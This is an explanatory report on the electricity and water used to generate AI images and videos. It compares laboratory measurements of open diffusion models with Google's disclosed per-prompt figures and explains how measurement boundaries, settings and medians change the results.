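# Energy and water costs of casual AI image generation

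## What it takes to make an AI image, and how the cost is counted

AI image generators produce a picture from a written request, a photograph or both. Most people use one through a phone app or a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, while the computing happens on racks of specialised chips in a data centre. The chips run on electricity, and many data centres evaporate water to cool them. Power stations also consume water. Estimates of the energy and water used to make one picture differ by a factor of ten or more, partly because generators differ and partly because the people measuring them count different things.

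This report is mostly about the energy and water used for inference, which means running a trained model to answer a request. Training, the long computation that produces the model, happens before anyone asks for a picture.

### From phone to data centre and back

Suppose someone uploads a selfie and asks for a 1980s version. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) promoted a shared prompt for this that was already going viral. The phone sends the photo and text over wifi or a mobile network to a data centre. OpenAI's guide for software developers, *Image generation*, describes a set-up in which a general chat model handles the conversation and calls the image model as a tool. Developers pay for the work of both models.

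Other models screen the request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists one policy check before the request reaches the generator, another on the text and the uploaded photo, and a third on the finished picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can add reasoning and web searches before drawing starts. One prompt can yield up to eight pictures, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*.

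Generating an image uses electricity in the data centre's AI chips, in the processors and memory that feed them, and in the cooling and power-conversion equipment. Some cooling systems also evaporate water, and more evaporates at the power stations that supply the electricity. The network equipment that sends the picture back and the phone that receives it use electricity too.

Users' devices and the networks can account for a significant part of the footprint. In *Understanding the Environmental Impact of Generative AI Services*, Berthelot, Caron and colleagues (2025) assessed a year of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, as a public web service with 75 million visits and 150 million images. They attributed more than 30% of the energy footprint and 45% of the carbon footprint to users' devices and the networks, including the manufacture of equipment. The service returned small images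 of 512 by 512 pixels. A modern generator that needs more computing would probably increase the data centre's share.

### How a generator makes a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model: it starts from random noise and removes the noise over a series of steps. Iyengar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models*, divide the work into text encoding, denoising and decoding. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers. A large network then passes repeatedly over a compressed version of the picture, which begins as noise, and each pass removes some of the noise under the guidance of the encoded prompt. Typical settings call for 10 to 50 of these denoising steps. At the end a decoder expands the result into pixels. If T is the number of steps, then

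total computation = text encoding + (T × one denoising step) + decoding.

The encoder and decoder each run once, while the denoising network runs at every step, so denoising takes most of the computation. Even at ten steps, it took more than 90% in every model that Iyengar and colleagues broke down this way. A common technique called classifier-free guidance makes the picture follow the prompt more closely by running the network both with and without the prompt at each step, which doubles the denoising computation.

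Chatbots, by contrast, produce text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predict each token from those before it. A model can generate an image in the same "autoregressive" way if its designers first create tokens that represent visual content. *X-Omni* (2025) describes a model that combines this method with diffusion. It generates image tokens in sequence, and a diffusion model turns them into pixels.

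The number of tokens matters in a token-based generator much as the number of steps does in a diffusion model. According to OpenAI's guide, its GPT Image models before gpt-image-2 use 272 tokens for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image at low quality, 1,056 at medium and 4,160 at high. An uploaded selfie adds input tokens. OpenAI states that waiting time and price rise in proportion to the number of tokens. Each new token normally requires another pass through the model, so a high-quality image plausibly uses many times as much energy as a low-quality one, although neither waiting time nor price is a measure of energy.

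How the main consumer products generate images is only partly public. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) identifies the older DALL·E generators as diffusion models and the image generator released in ChatGPT in March 2025 as autoregressive. Outsiders disagree about the rest of that system. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), which used 10,000 sample images from each of two kinds of decoder as a reference, concludes that a diffusion component produces the final pixels. *VTBench* (2025) infers an autoregressive design without a diffusion pipeline, partly because the model tends to "restore" unreadable lettering into coherent words. OpenAI declined to say whether Images 2.0, released in April 2026, was diffusion, autoregressive or a hybrid, according to The Next Web, and OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 doesn't specify an architecture either. OpenAI prices the newer models by the image token,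 but that is weak evidence of how they generate images. *BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025), a paper from outside Google, classifies Google's Nano Banana as a hybrid.

Laboratory measurements of open diffusion models therefore carry over to ChatGPT or Gemini, Google's chatbot, only by analogy.

### What sets the energy used

The amount of computation a diffusion model needs to make an image depends mainly on the number of steps, the resolution and the size of the model. More steps mean more passes through the model, and each pass takes more computation when the resolution is higher or the model has more parameters (the numbers it learned in training).

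Iyengar and colleagues ran Qwen-Image, an open model with 20 billion parameters, at settings that ranged from a small picture in ten steps without guidance to a large one in fifty steps with it. Energy per image rose about seventyfold across that range, less than the 160-fold increase expected from five times the steps, twice the work per step and sixteen times the pixels. One explanation they offer is that small pictures leave the chip under-used, so each pixel takes more energy. Running Flux, another open model, at 32-bit numerical precision used roughly seven times as much energy as running it at 16-bit.

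An image model's size alone is a poor guide to its energy use. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared open image models at their default settings and found that Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, with 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion. They attribute this largely to the number of steps, which was 50 for Hunyuan-DiT and 28 for Stable Diffusion. Someone who asks a chatbot for a 1980s portrait usually doesn't see these settings.

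Batching, which means serving several requests together, depends on the operator and not on the picture. Chips do the most work per unit of energy when they are busy, so a server that handles eight requests at once normally spends less on each than a server that handles them one by one. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, use the obvious accounting rule for diffusion models:

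energy per image = energy of the batch ÷ number of images in the batch.

In tests by Chung, Wu and colleagues, larger batches cut the energy text models use per token by a factor of three to five. Image generators may gain less, because diffusion models already draw close to a chip's maximum power, and each picture takes so long that a service cannot run as many at once without making people wait. Still, Iyengar and colleagues generated images one at a time, so a busy commercial service that fills its batches could use somewhat less energy per image on the same hardware.

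### Units: energy, power and the building around the chips

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy. One watt is one joule per second, so a chip that draws 500 watts for four seconds uses 2,000 joules. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. A kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household bills, is 1,000 Wh. Power determines how large a grid connection a data centre needs, while the electricity used to make a picture is measured as energy.

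MIT Technology Review estimated that generating a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium takes 2,282 joules, or about 0.63 watt-hours (1 Wh is 3,600 joules). Futurism's *High Voltage* repeats the joule figure.

Confusing these quantities leads to errors. Some estimates multiply a chip's maximum rated power by its running time, though chips rarely draw the maximum throughout. Chung, Liu and colleagues found that this method overstated energy by as much as 4.1 times, with the worst case being a small text model. Mislabelled figures can also cause errors. Iyengar and colleagues label both their joule and watt-hour figures "per image", but the joule figures are totals for a hundred images. Anyone who converts them to watt-hours without dividing by 100 will get a per-image figure 100 times too high.

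Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's average as 1.09, meaning that overhead adds 9% to the electricity used for computing. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water a data centre consumes on site for each kilowatt-hour its computing equipment uses. Google's figure was 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, or 1.15 millilitres per watt-hour. Lowering one ratio can raise the other, because evaporating water often saves the electricity that mechanical cooling would need.

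Water withdrawal is all the water a site takes in. Consumption is the part it does not return, mostly because the water has evaporated. At Google, consumption is 80% of withdrawals. On-site water is what the data centre itself consumes, while indirect water is what power stations consume in generating its electricity. Google's per-prompt water figure does not include indirect water.

### Where the counting stops

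Every published figure has a measurement boundary, a list of what it counts. Elsworth and colleagues measured the energy used by a typical Gemini text prompt with two different boundaries. The fuller count, taken across Google's whole fleet, was 2.4 times the count for the AI chips alone in its most efficient data centres. In the fuller count, the AI chips used 58% of the energy, the host processors and memory used 25%, and the rest went to idle machines held in reserve and to the building. These shares are for text, and images could differ.

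| Work | What its energy figure counts |
|---|---|
| Iyengar and colleagues | The AI chip's use above its idle level, one image at a time |
| Chung, Liu and colleagues | The AI chip on a busy server, shared across a batch |
| MIT Technology Review, via Futurism | The AI chip, doubled to allow for cooling and other needs |
| Elsworth and colleagues | AI chips, host processors and memory, idle machines, building overhead |
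| Berthelot and colleagues | Servers, networks, users' devices and training, including the manufacture of equipment |

The right boundary depends on the question. Counting only the chip's energy works for comparing two models, but estimating how much a service adds to electricity demand requires at least Google's wider count, which still excludes outside networks, users' devices and training.

### Typical, average and additional images

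Google reports the median, the middle value when prompts are ranked by energy use. Elsworth and colleagues prefer it to the mean because a small share of very demanding prompts pulls the mean well above what most users' prompts consume. The median is reasonable for describing a typical request but a poor basis for calculating totals. If nine out of ten images use 0.5 Wh each and the other uses 10 Wh, the median is 0.5 Wh and the mean is 1.45 Wh. Multiplying the median by ten gives 5 Wh, about a third of the 14.5 Wh actually used.

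The average energy per image is the total energy divided by the number of images, whereas the marginal energy is the extra energy that one more image causes. The two differ widely when equipment draws power regardless of traffic. Berthelot and colleagues point out that a fixed-line network has a basic consumption that covers demand up to its capacity, so additional data may add very little until the operator has to expand. This is less true of mobile networks. Reserve servers are similar to fixed-line networks: Google spreads their energy over every prompt, although a single extra prompt does not switch them on. If demand keeps growing, however, operators buy more machines, so energy use that one extra image would not change can rise with millions of them.

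### What counts as casual use

Casual use means generating images for amusement or social sharing, such as the 1980s selfie, with no commercial or professional purpose. These images are hard to isolate in the data because providers don't count them by purpose.

OpenAI's total of more than 3 billion images a week covers both ChatGPT and its API, which other companies use to build the image models into their own products. Counting the two separately would not distinguish casual images from those made for work. The announcement that promoted the selfie prompt also offered ChatGPT users templates for flyers and product photos, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That's Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026) describes the previous version as part of a bid to attract professionals. The API images include some that people make for fun in other companies' apps.

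Reading the prompts would only sometimes show whether an image was made for casual use, since the same portrait might amuse a group of friends or go on a freelancer's business page. Posts on social media do not give a usable count either, because someone may generate five versions and share one. A provider's total for all purposes is therefore an upper limit on its casual use, and any lower number depends on an assumption about what fraction of the total is casual.

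## Laboratory measurements of energy per image

Most public figures for the energy used to generate an AI image come from researchers who download an open model, run it on a machine they control and measure the electricity it uses. Outsiders can repeat these tests, but not a company's own measurements. Each result applies to a particular model at particular settings, and the results range from less than 0.01 watt-hours per image to more than 30.

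### The phone-charge claim

The claim that making an AI image uses as much energy as charging a phone goes back to *Power Hungry Processing* (2023) by Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell. They compared 88 models on ten tasks, including image generation. For images, they chose the eight most popular generators on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. All eight were versions or offshoots of Stable Diffusion. They gave each model 1,000 prompts from each of three collections, one prompt at a time, and ran every set ten times. They used a rented server with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs and added up the energy used by the GPUs, CPU and memory with a program called CodeCarbon.

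Image generation used the most energy of the ten tasks, with a mean of 2.907 kWh per 1,000 images, or 2.9 Wh each. The models differed so much that the standard deviation, 3.31 kWh, was larger than the mean. The median was 1.35 Wh per image, and the heaviest model used 11.49 Wh. If the mean is a simple average over the eight models, the heaviest one accounts for about half of the total, and the other seven average 1.7 Wh. All the figures are somewhat high because the readings include the idle power of seven of the server's eight chips.

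Text generation took 0.047 kWh per 1,000 prompts, so an image used about 60 times as much energy as a piece of text. That ratio is a poor guide to chatbots because the text models were small, such as GPT-2, and wrote only ten new tokens per prompt, while a chatbot's answer can run to hundreds. In May 2025, MIT Technology Review estimated that an answer from a large model, Llama 3.1 405B, took 6,706 joules, about three times as much as a Stable Diffusion 3 image, as relayed by the software developer Simon Willison.

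Luccioni and colleagues illustrated the scale of these measurements by comparing image generation with charging a smartphone. The first version of their paper used a US Environmental Protection Agency estimate of 0.012 kWh per charge, so 1,000 images from the heaviest model equalled 950 charges, or "nearly 1 charge per image generation", as quoted in a forum post by Zarxrax. The agency's estimate later changed to 0.022 kWh, and the revised paper therefore gives 522 charges, or around half a charge per image. The measured energy stayed at 11.49 Wh per image.

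The model was almost certainly Stable Diffusion XL base 1.0. Luccioni and colleagues report that it had the highest carbon emissions of the image generators, and since every test ran in the same region of Amazon's cloud, it should also have used the most energy. But its carbon figure doesn't fit the phone comparison well. At their stated grid intensity of 297.6 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, 1,594 grams per 1,000 images implies about 5.4 kWh, less than half of 11.49 kWh. At 5.4 kWh per 1,000 images, each image took about a quarter of a phone charge. An image from the median model took about 6% of a charge.

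Press coverage presented the worst case as typical. In *Generating AI Images Uses as Much Energy as Charging Your Phone*, Gizmodo named Midjourney and DALL·E, which Luccioni and colleagues had not tested, and wrote that such models "may produce more carbon than driving 4 miles". The researchers had calculated 4.1 miles for 1,000 images from the most carbon-intensive generator they tested, which is less than seven metres of driving per image.

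### Differences between models

Nineteen months later, Bertazzini, Albisani and colleagues (2025) at the University of Florence tested a wider set of generators on cheaper equipment. For *The Hidden Cost of an Image*, they ran 17 open diffusion models on a workstation with a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. They varied the image size, prompt length and numerical precision over 9,180 runs, and left each model at its default number of steps. The energy figures from CodeCarbon again covered the graphics card, processor and memory.

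The median energy per image across all settings ranged from 0.086 Wh for LCM-SSD-1B to 4.08 Wh for Lumina, a factor of 47. LCM-SSD-1B was made by distillation, in which developers train a model to imitate a slower one in fewer steps. Models that use a U-Net, the older type of denoising network, generally used less energy than those that use a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. The models also differ in size and number of steps, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of network type.

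The effect of image size on energy use varied between models. Quadrupling the number of pixels, from 512 by 512 to 1,024 by 1,024, raised energy use by a factor of 3.85 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.75 in Lumina, but only 1.33 in SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. Three models in the PixArt family used almost the same energy at both sizes. They used considerably more for a rectangular image of 768 by 1,024 pixels, although it has fewer pixels than the larger square. Bertazzini and colleagues suspect that PixArt's developers trained it mainly on square images.

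Quantization saves memory by storing a model's numbers in fewer bits, but in their tests most of the 17 models used more energy in an 8-bit version, by as much as 65%. The largest saving was 12%. The likely reason is that 8-bit arithmetic requires extra conversions, and its savings outweigh them only when the chip has a lot of work to do. Chung and colleagues found this pattern in text models, in *Where Do the Joules Go?*. With 8 to 16 requests at once, the 8-bit version used more energy in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%. With 65 to 256 requests, it used less in 11 of 12 comparisons, by a median of 11%. If image models behave similarly, quantization could save energy on a busy commercial server even though it usually increased energy use on the Florence workstation.

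Bertazzini and colleagues compared prompts of one or two words with versions that averaged 14 and 33 words, and found no statistically significant effect on energy use in any model. This makes sense for a diffusion model, because the text encoder usually converts a prompt into a list of fixed length, however short the prompt is. In a preliminary test, the subject of the picture didn't matter either. The prompt's wording could still affect energy use in a chatbot that reasons about a request before drawing.

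Better pictures did not reliably take more energy to generate. The Florence team judged quality with FID, a statistic that compares features of the generated images with those of real photographs, where a lower score is better. Flash SD3, a distilled version of Stable Diffusion 3, had the best score of the 17 models while using little energy, and Lumina had the worst score and the highest energy use. Lumina's position is partly an artefact, because its developers tuned it for pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and above, and its small pictures were poor. The scores also rest on only 396 images per model, which is few for this kind of statistic, and FID does not measure whether someone got the picture they wanted. Still, the result is good evidence that an operator can choose an efficient model without an obvious loss of quality.

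### Predicting energy from computation

Iyengar and colleagues asked whether someone could calculate the energy of an image without measuring it. They counted the arithmetic operations each of four diffusion models performs, measured the energy on three kinds of Nvidia chip, and fitted a formula of this form:

energy = A × (number of operations)^α × adjustments for the chip, the precision and the picture size

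Here A is a constant and α describes how energy grows with computation. If α were 1, doubling the operations would double the energy. The fitted values on the A100 were 0.969 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 0.989 for Flux and 0.992 for Qwen-Image, so energy is nearly proportional to computation. Within each of these models, the formula explained more than 92% of the variation. When the team fitted it to two models and predicted the third, the predictions agreed well with the measurements, except for Qwen-Image's smallest pictures. For Stable Diffusion 2, which uses a U-Net instead of a transformer, the formula still ranked the settings correctly, but the predicted amounts were less precise.

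The paper's best-known range, 0.051 to 3.58 Wh per image, covers only Qwen-Image on an A100 at 16-bit precision. The full set of measurements runs from about 0.009 Wh, for a small ten-step picture from Stable Diffusion 2, to 33.6 Wh, for a 1,024-pixel picture from Flux, a large model, with 50 steps, guidance and 32-bit precision. At those wasteful settings, one image used as much energy as one and a half phone charges by the revised estimate. The same picture took 4.3 Wh at 16-bit precision.

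A worked example shows how far two ordinary settings can move the figure. Take Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on an A100, at 16-bit precision and with guidance. Iyengar and colleagues recorded 456,000 joules for 100 pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels at 30 steps. Dividing by 100 gives 4,560 joules per picture, and dividing again by 3,600 gives 1.27 Wh. The same conversion for other settings gives these results, in watt-hours per image:

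| Picture size in pixels | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 512 × 512 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 768 × 768 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 1.18 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 0.43 | 1.27 | 2.09 |

Energy rises almost in proportion to the number of steps. It rises a little more slowly than the number of pixels, because the prompt takes the same number of tokens at every image size. Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses one token for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels, plus 333 for the prompt. Going from a 512-pixel square to a 1,024-pixel square quadruples the number of patches from 1,024 to 4,096, but the total number of tokens rises from 1,357 to 4,429, a factor of 3.3. Computation rises by a factor of about 3.6, because the model compares every token with every other, and that work grows faster than the number of tokens. The measured energy at 30 steps rose by a factor of 3.5.

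An energy figure for Stable Diffusion is not very informative without the settings used. With the same model and chip, a 1,024-pixel picture made in fifty steps uses 16 times as much energy as a 512-pixel draft made in ten. Turning off guidance would lower the 1.27 Wh to 0.64 Wh, while 32-bit precision would raise it to 9 Wh.

Iyengar and colleagues hope that their method will extend to closed commercial models. In principle it could, but the calculation requires the number of layers in the network, their width and the number of steps, which OpenAI doesn't disclose for its newest image generator.

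### Busy servers and newer chips

Researchers disagree about whether a test should generate one picture at a time. Luccioni and colleagues tested this way because real requests vary and can be difficult to group. Iyengar and colleagues argue that services often process requests in sequence. Chung and colleagues object that a single request leaves the chip under-used and inflates the energy figure. Their objection is persuasive for a service that makes billions of images a week, since another request is nearly always waiting, but it probably matters less for images than for text.

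To imitate a commercial service, Chung and colleagues used production serving software and two recent data-centre chips, Nvidia's H100 and B200. They tried different batch sizes and numbers of chips for each model, left the number of steps and the resolution at their defaults, and counted only the energy of the AI chips. Energy per image still varied by a factor of 20 between models, which had 0.6 billion to 12 billion parameters and took 20 to 50 steps. Bertazzini and colleagues found a wider spread, partly because they included distilled models that need only a few steps.

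The 20-fold comparison uses each model's most efficient configuration on the B200, so it is close to a best case. An operator that wants to deliver images quickly may have to use smaller batches and more energy per image.

Newer chips reduced energy use modestly. Chung and colleagues compared the B200 with the older H100 under the same limits on waiting time, set at 10, 30 and 60 seconds for images. The B200 used less energy in 18 of 21 image comparisons, with a median saving of 15% across all 21. The median saving for text models was 35%. The H100 sometimes used less energy with smaller image generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which cannot use a B200's full capacity. On this evidence, an operator would save more energy by halving the number of steps than by moving to the next generation of chips. The older measurements, from A100 servers and gaming cards, may still overstate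 what a modern data centre uses for the same model.

### Video

Generating a video takes more energy than generating an image because a video has many frames. In the tests by Chung and colleagues, one video took between 26 kilojoules and 1.16 megajoules (about 7 to 322 Wh), generally ten to a hundred times as much as an image. HunyuanVideo, which makes 129 frames at 720p, used the most. As with images, a model's parameter count was a poor guide to its energy use. CogVideoX 1.5, with 5 billion parameters, used more energy than Wan 2.1, with 14 billion, largely because it produced larger frames.

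The range widens with other models. *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (2025) compares seven open video generators at their default settings, counting energy used by the processor and memory as well as the AI chip. AnimateDiff, which needs only four steps, used 0.14 Wh per clip. LTX-Video used about 3.7 Wh, slightly less than Bertazzini and colleagues' median for a still image from Lumina. The larger version of Wan 2.1 used more than 415 Wh.

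Wan 2.1 also shows that results can differ widely between laboratories. Chung and colleagues put the same 14-billion-parameter model at roughly 80 Wh, about a quarter of HunyuanVideo's energy and less than a fifth of the other figure. Both teams used default settings, but defaults can differ between software packages. Chung and colleagues generated fairly small frames of 480 by 832 pixels. Larger frames or more steps in the other test could account for much of the gap.

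MIT Technology Review estimated that generating a five-second video clip takes 3.4 million joules, or 944 Wh, according to TechRadar's *You'll be as annoyed as me when you learn how much energy*. Willison says the magazine used a version of CogVideoX and described the result as 700 times the energy of a high-quality image. Dividing 3.4 million by 700 gives about 4,900 joules, so that image must have used more energy than the standard 2,282-joule one. The clip takes about 1,500 times the energy of the standard image.

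People who make video clips for fun can therefore use far more energy than people who make pictures. But videos vary even more than images, so an energy figure for a video needs to be given with its length, frame size and number of steps.

### From the chip to the whole service

MIT Technology Review published a figure of 2,282 joules for an image made with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. According to Futurism, the magazine doubled a bench measurement of the AI chip, which used 1,141 joules, or 0.32 Wh. Chung and colleagues put AI chips at 50% to 70% of a data centre's power, which would justify multiplying by 1.4 to 2, so the published figure is at the cautious end. The chip's 0.32 Wh is about a quarter of the 1.27 Wh that the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 took in the worked example, a plausible difference for a smaller model on a different machine.

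CodeCarbon and similar programs introduce measurement error because they read sensors in the computer or estimate the consumption of its parts, which misses some of the electricity the machine draws from the wall. In *Understanding the Environmental Impact of Generative AI Services*, Berthelot and colleagues compared a software meter with an external power meter while training Stable Diffusion, and the readings differed by around 20%. An error of that size matters when a researcher compares two similar models, but it is small relative to the tenfold or greater differences between settings.

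The same team included the most sources of emissions beyond the chip itself. They attributed 463 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to the Stable Diffusion website over a year, or 3.1 grams for each of its 150 million images. That is about twice the 1.6 grams per image that Luccioni and colleagues attributed to their heaviest model. The website used a smaller model and returned small pictures, so the difference comes mostly from the additional sources counted.

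Two parts of the calculation are uncertain. Berthelot and colleagues measured the number of visits, but they assumed that half of them led to a request and that each request returned four pictures. If visitors made fewer requests, the training footprint would be divided among fewer images. The team also estimated the training energy by repeating a small part of the training with a power meter and scaling up the result, which gave about 62,000 kWh for three versions of the model. This is about 0.4 Wh per image, similar to the energy used to generate a picture in many bench tests. If the same model were used on a site with billions of images, the training energy per image would be negligible. Berthelot and colleagues left out water because they found no reliable data.

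### Energy per finished picture

People rarely stop at the first result. *Towards Sustainable Creativity Support* (Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which architecture students wrote an average of 39 prompts in a session of about 80 minutes. At 1.27 Wh per picture and one picture per prompt, such a session would use about 50 Wh. The energy used to get one good image can depend as much on the number of attempts as on the model's efficiency.

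Paludan and colleagues tested whether a different interface could reduce this waste. They asked 24 design students to create characters for four kinds of story, with about five minutes for each. The generator was based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ran on a local computer. Each student tried four versions, which differed in whether they returned one picture or four per prompt and whether the pictures were finished or rough. The rough pictures stopped after 20 of the 30 denoising steps, and the student could press a button to continue. The students did not know that the experiment was about energy.

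Generating rough pictures instead of finished ones saved an average of 0.84 Wh per task, and generating one picture at a time instead of four saved about 1.8 Wh. Neither change significantly affected the students' scores on the Creativity Support Index, a questionnaire about how well a tool helps with creative work. With only 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and the interviews suggest that it did. Twenty of the 24 students preferred four pictures at a time, mainly because they liked having options to compare, and 15 preferred finished pictures to rough ones.

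Some students became more favourable to the rough pictures after hearing that the purpose was to save energy. Seventeen thought companies were mainly responsible for the environmental impact of AI tools, and seventeen wanted the tools to show that impact clearly. The experiment involved design students with an assignment, so it is indirect evidence about people who make pictures for amusement. It still suggests a practical option that the hardware tests don't cover. A service could start with one picture or a quick draft, and use the rest of the energy only if the user asks for more.

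### Commercial image generators

None of these measurements includes the generators behind ChatGPT, Gemini or Midjourney. Bertazzini and colleagues left out DALL·E and Midjourney because they could not run them on their own machine. According to Willison, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google declined to give MIT Technology Review's reporters useful energy figures. The tests also cover only diffusion models that start from a text prompt, so they don't directly measure generators that build a picture token by token or edit an uploaded selfie.

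Bench tests also leave out the spare machines that a commercial service keeps switched on, and only the operator knows how many there are. The tests cover only the time the model is working, and even the seven idle chips in Luccioni and colleagues' readings do not represent this spare capacity.

Commercial products run other models alongside the image generator. Iyengar and colleagues left these out and described their contribution as typically minor. That is reasonable for a quick prompt check, but less so for a chatbot that reasons at length before generating an image. In the tests by Chung and colleagues, open text models used an average of 4,625 joules (1.28 Wh) to reason through a graduate-level science question, compared with 184 joules for an ordinary chat reply. Planning a picture probably takes much less reasoning, but if it took as much, it would use about the same energy as generating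 a large 30-step image with Stable Diffusion 3.5.

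## What companies have disclosed about running services

The operator of an AI service can measure the energy used by spare machines, safety checks and cooling, which bench tests leave out. Google has done so for text prompts in its Gemini app. *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, by two Google executives (Vahdat and Dean, 2025), puts the median prompt at 0.24 Wh in May 2025. OpenAI and Mistral, a French AI company, have also published figures for their chatbots. No company appears to have published how much energy it uses to make an image.

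### How Google reached 0.24 watt-hours

Elsworth and colleagues started by identifying every language model that serves the Gemini app, including the supporting models that classify, rank and route prompts. They found the machines assigned to each model and measured power at the machines' power supplies. Over a period of at least a day, they calculated:

energy per prompt = sum over all machines of (power × time assigned to the model × PUE) ÷ number of prompts

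The assigned time includes periods when a machine is on but has no work, so the total covers idle capacity. Of the 0.24 Wh, the AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the host processors and memory used 0.06 Wh, and idle machines used 0.02 Wh. These add up to 0.22 Wh, and multiplying by Google's PUE of 1.09 gives the total of 0.24 Wh.

Each narrowing of the measurement boundary lowers the figure:

| What the figure counts | Wh per median prompt |
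|---|---|
| Everything in Google's method | 0.24 |
| The same without building overhead | 0.22 |
| AI chips, host processors and memory in use | 0.20 |
| AI chips in use | 0.14 |
| AI chips in use, in the most efficient tenth of data centres | 0.10 |

Google compares its 0.24 Wh with the 0.10 Wh in the last row, which it presents as the result of the usual, narrower method. The narrower measurement boundary accounts for only a factor of 1.7 in that gap. The remaining factor of 1.4 comes from including only the most efficient data centres, which imitates a bench test on busy machines. Vahdat and Dean attribute the 0.10 Wh to counting only active chips and don't mention the choice of data centres.

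The factor of 1.7 is the more useful one for estimating a whole service's energy use from a chip measurement. It would turn MIT Technology Review's chip reading of 0.32 Wh into 0.55 Wh, rather than the 0.63 Wh the magazine got by doubling. That difference is small compared with the differences between image models.

A less busy service could need a larger factor. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) modelled the world's text-to-video services and estimated that each clip takes 24.4 Wh of chip energy but about 100 Wh in all, a factor of 4.1. That total includes training and storage, and running the models accounts for about two-thirds of it, so the factor without training is roughly 2.8. These factors are modelled, not measured like Google's, but a video or image service may well have more idle capacity than Gemini's text service.

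### The 33-fold fall in a year

Between May 2024 and May 2025, according to Elsworth and colleagues, the energy used by the median prompt fell by a factor of 33. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. (The two multiply to 32, and rounding explains the difference.) Their list of improvements includes:

- "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each request;
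- lower numerical precision;
- distilled models such as Gemini Flash, which are small enough to serve in larger batches;
- speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them;
- software that moves models between machines as demand changes.

A 33-fold fall to 0.24 Wh implies a starting point of about 8 Wh, which is high for a text prompt. In 2023, the data scientist Alex de Vries estimated about 3 Wh for GPT-3.5, and Elsworth and colleagues cite that estimate among the older, higher ones.

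Google's definition of the median may explain part of the fall. Google ranks its models, rather than individual prompts, by average energy per prompt. It then publishes the average for the model that handles the prompt at the halfway point. A long prompt to that model therefore raises the published figure, but the energy used by more demanding models doesn't affect it.

With this definition, a modest change in traffic can change the median greatly. Suppose, as a hypothetical traffic split, that 55% of prompts go to a model that uses 8 Wh and 45% to one that uses 0.24 Wh. The median is 8 Wh. If another 10% of prompts move to the lighter model, the median falls 33-fold to 0.24 Wh, while the mean drops only from 4.5 to 3.7 Wh. Google's mean may have fallen as steeply as its median, but Elsworth and colleagues don't separate the effect of moving users to smaller models from the effect of making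 each model more efficient. The 33-fold fall in Google's median therefore isn't a reliable guide to how much its mean energy per prompt fell.

It is an even weaker guide to images. Some of these methods also work for image generators, but Google hasn't said how much energy they saved in image generation.

Google's total electricity consumption rose even as its efficiency improved. *Our approach to energy innovation and AI’s environmental footprint* reports growth of 27% in 2024, which the company attributes to the expansion of its business and services.

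### Disputes over Google's figure

The main limitation for anyone interested in images is that Google counted only text prompts. In Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025), Savannah Goodman, Google's head of advanced energy labs, explained that people had asked most consistently about text and that there was little consensus on how to measure even that. This was a fair reason to begin with text in 2025, but a weaker one for having no image figure at the end of 2026, since the method needs only machine power, machine time and a count of requests, all of which Google has for its image models.

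Critics also object that the median hides heavy requests. In MIT Technology Review's *Google has released data on how much energy an AI prompt uses*, Dean accepted that some prompts use much more energy, such as a request for a detailed synopsis of dozens of books. Mytton accepts Google's reasons for using the median in a largely favourable review, *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, but also asks for the energy per token and the upper percentiles, which would show how demanding the heaviest requests are.

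Even a mean wouldn't let readers calculate the total, because Google doesn't disclose how many prompts it handles. Elsworth and colleagues divide by that number to get their result but don't state it. Mytton adds that they don't define a prompt precisely and that "Gemini Apps" leaves out other Google products, such as the AI answers in Google Search. It is also unclear whether the figures include data centres that other companies operate for Google.

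Training is a larger omission, which Elsworth and colleagues leave to future work. *Google says it dropped the energy cost of AI queries by 33x* points out that Google must know how much energy training took and could estimate how many requests a model will handle in its lifetime. Training's share of energy use is uncertain. Mytton writes that training has so far used most of AI's energy, while Coignion and colleagues put it at about a third of the electricity for video generation. Their estimate relies on a few published training runs of small open models, and neither figure establishes training's share for a commercial image generator.

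Google's energy and water figures exclude hardware manufacturing, but its carbon figure includes it, so the complaint that Google ignores manufacturing is only partly right. The carbon figure is 0.033 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per prompt, which Google rounds to 0.03. Electricity accounts for 0.023 grams of this, and the hardware accounts for most or all of the other 0.010.

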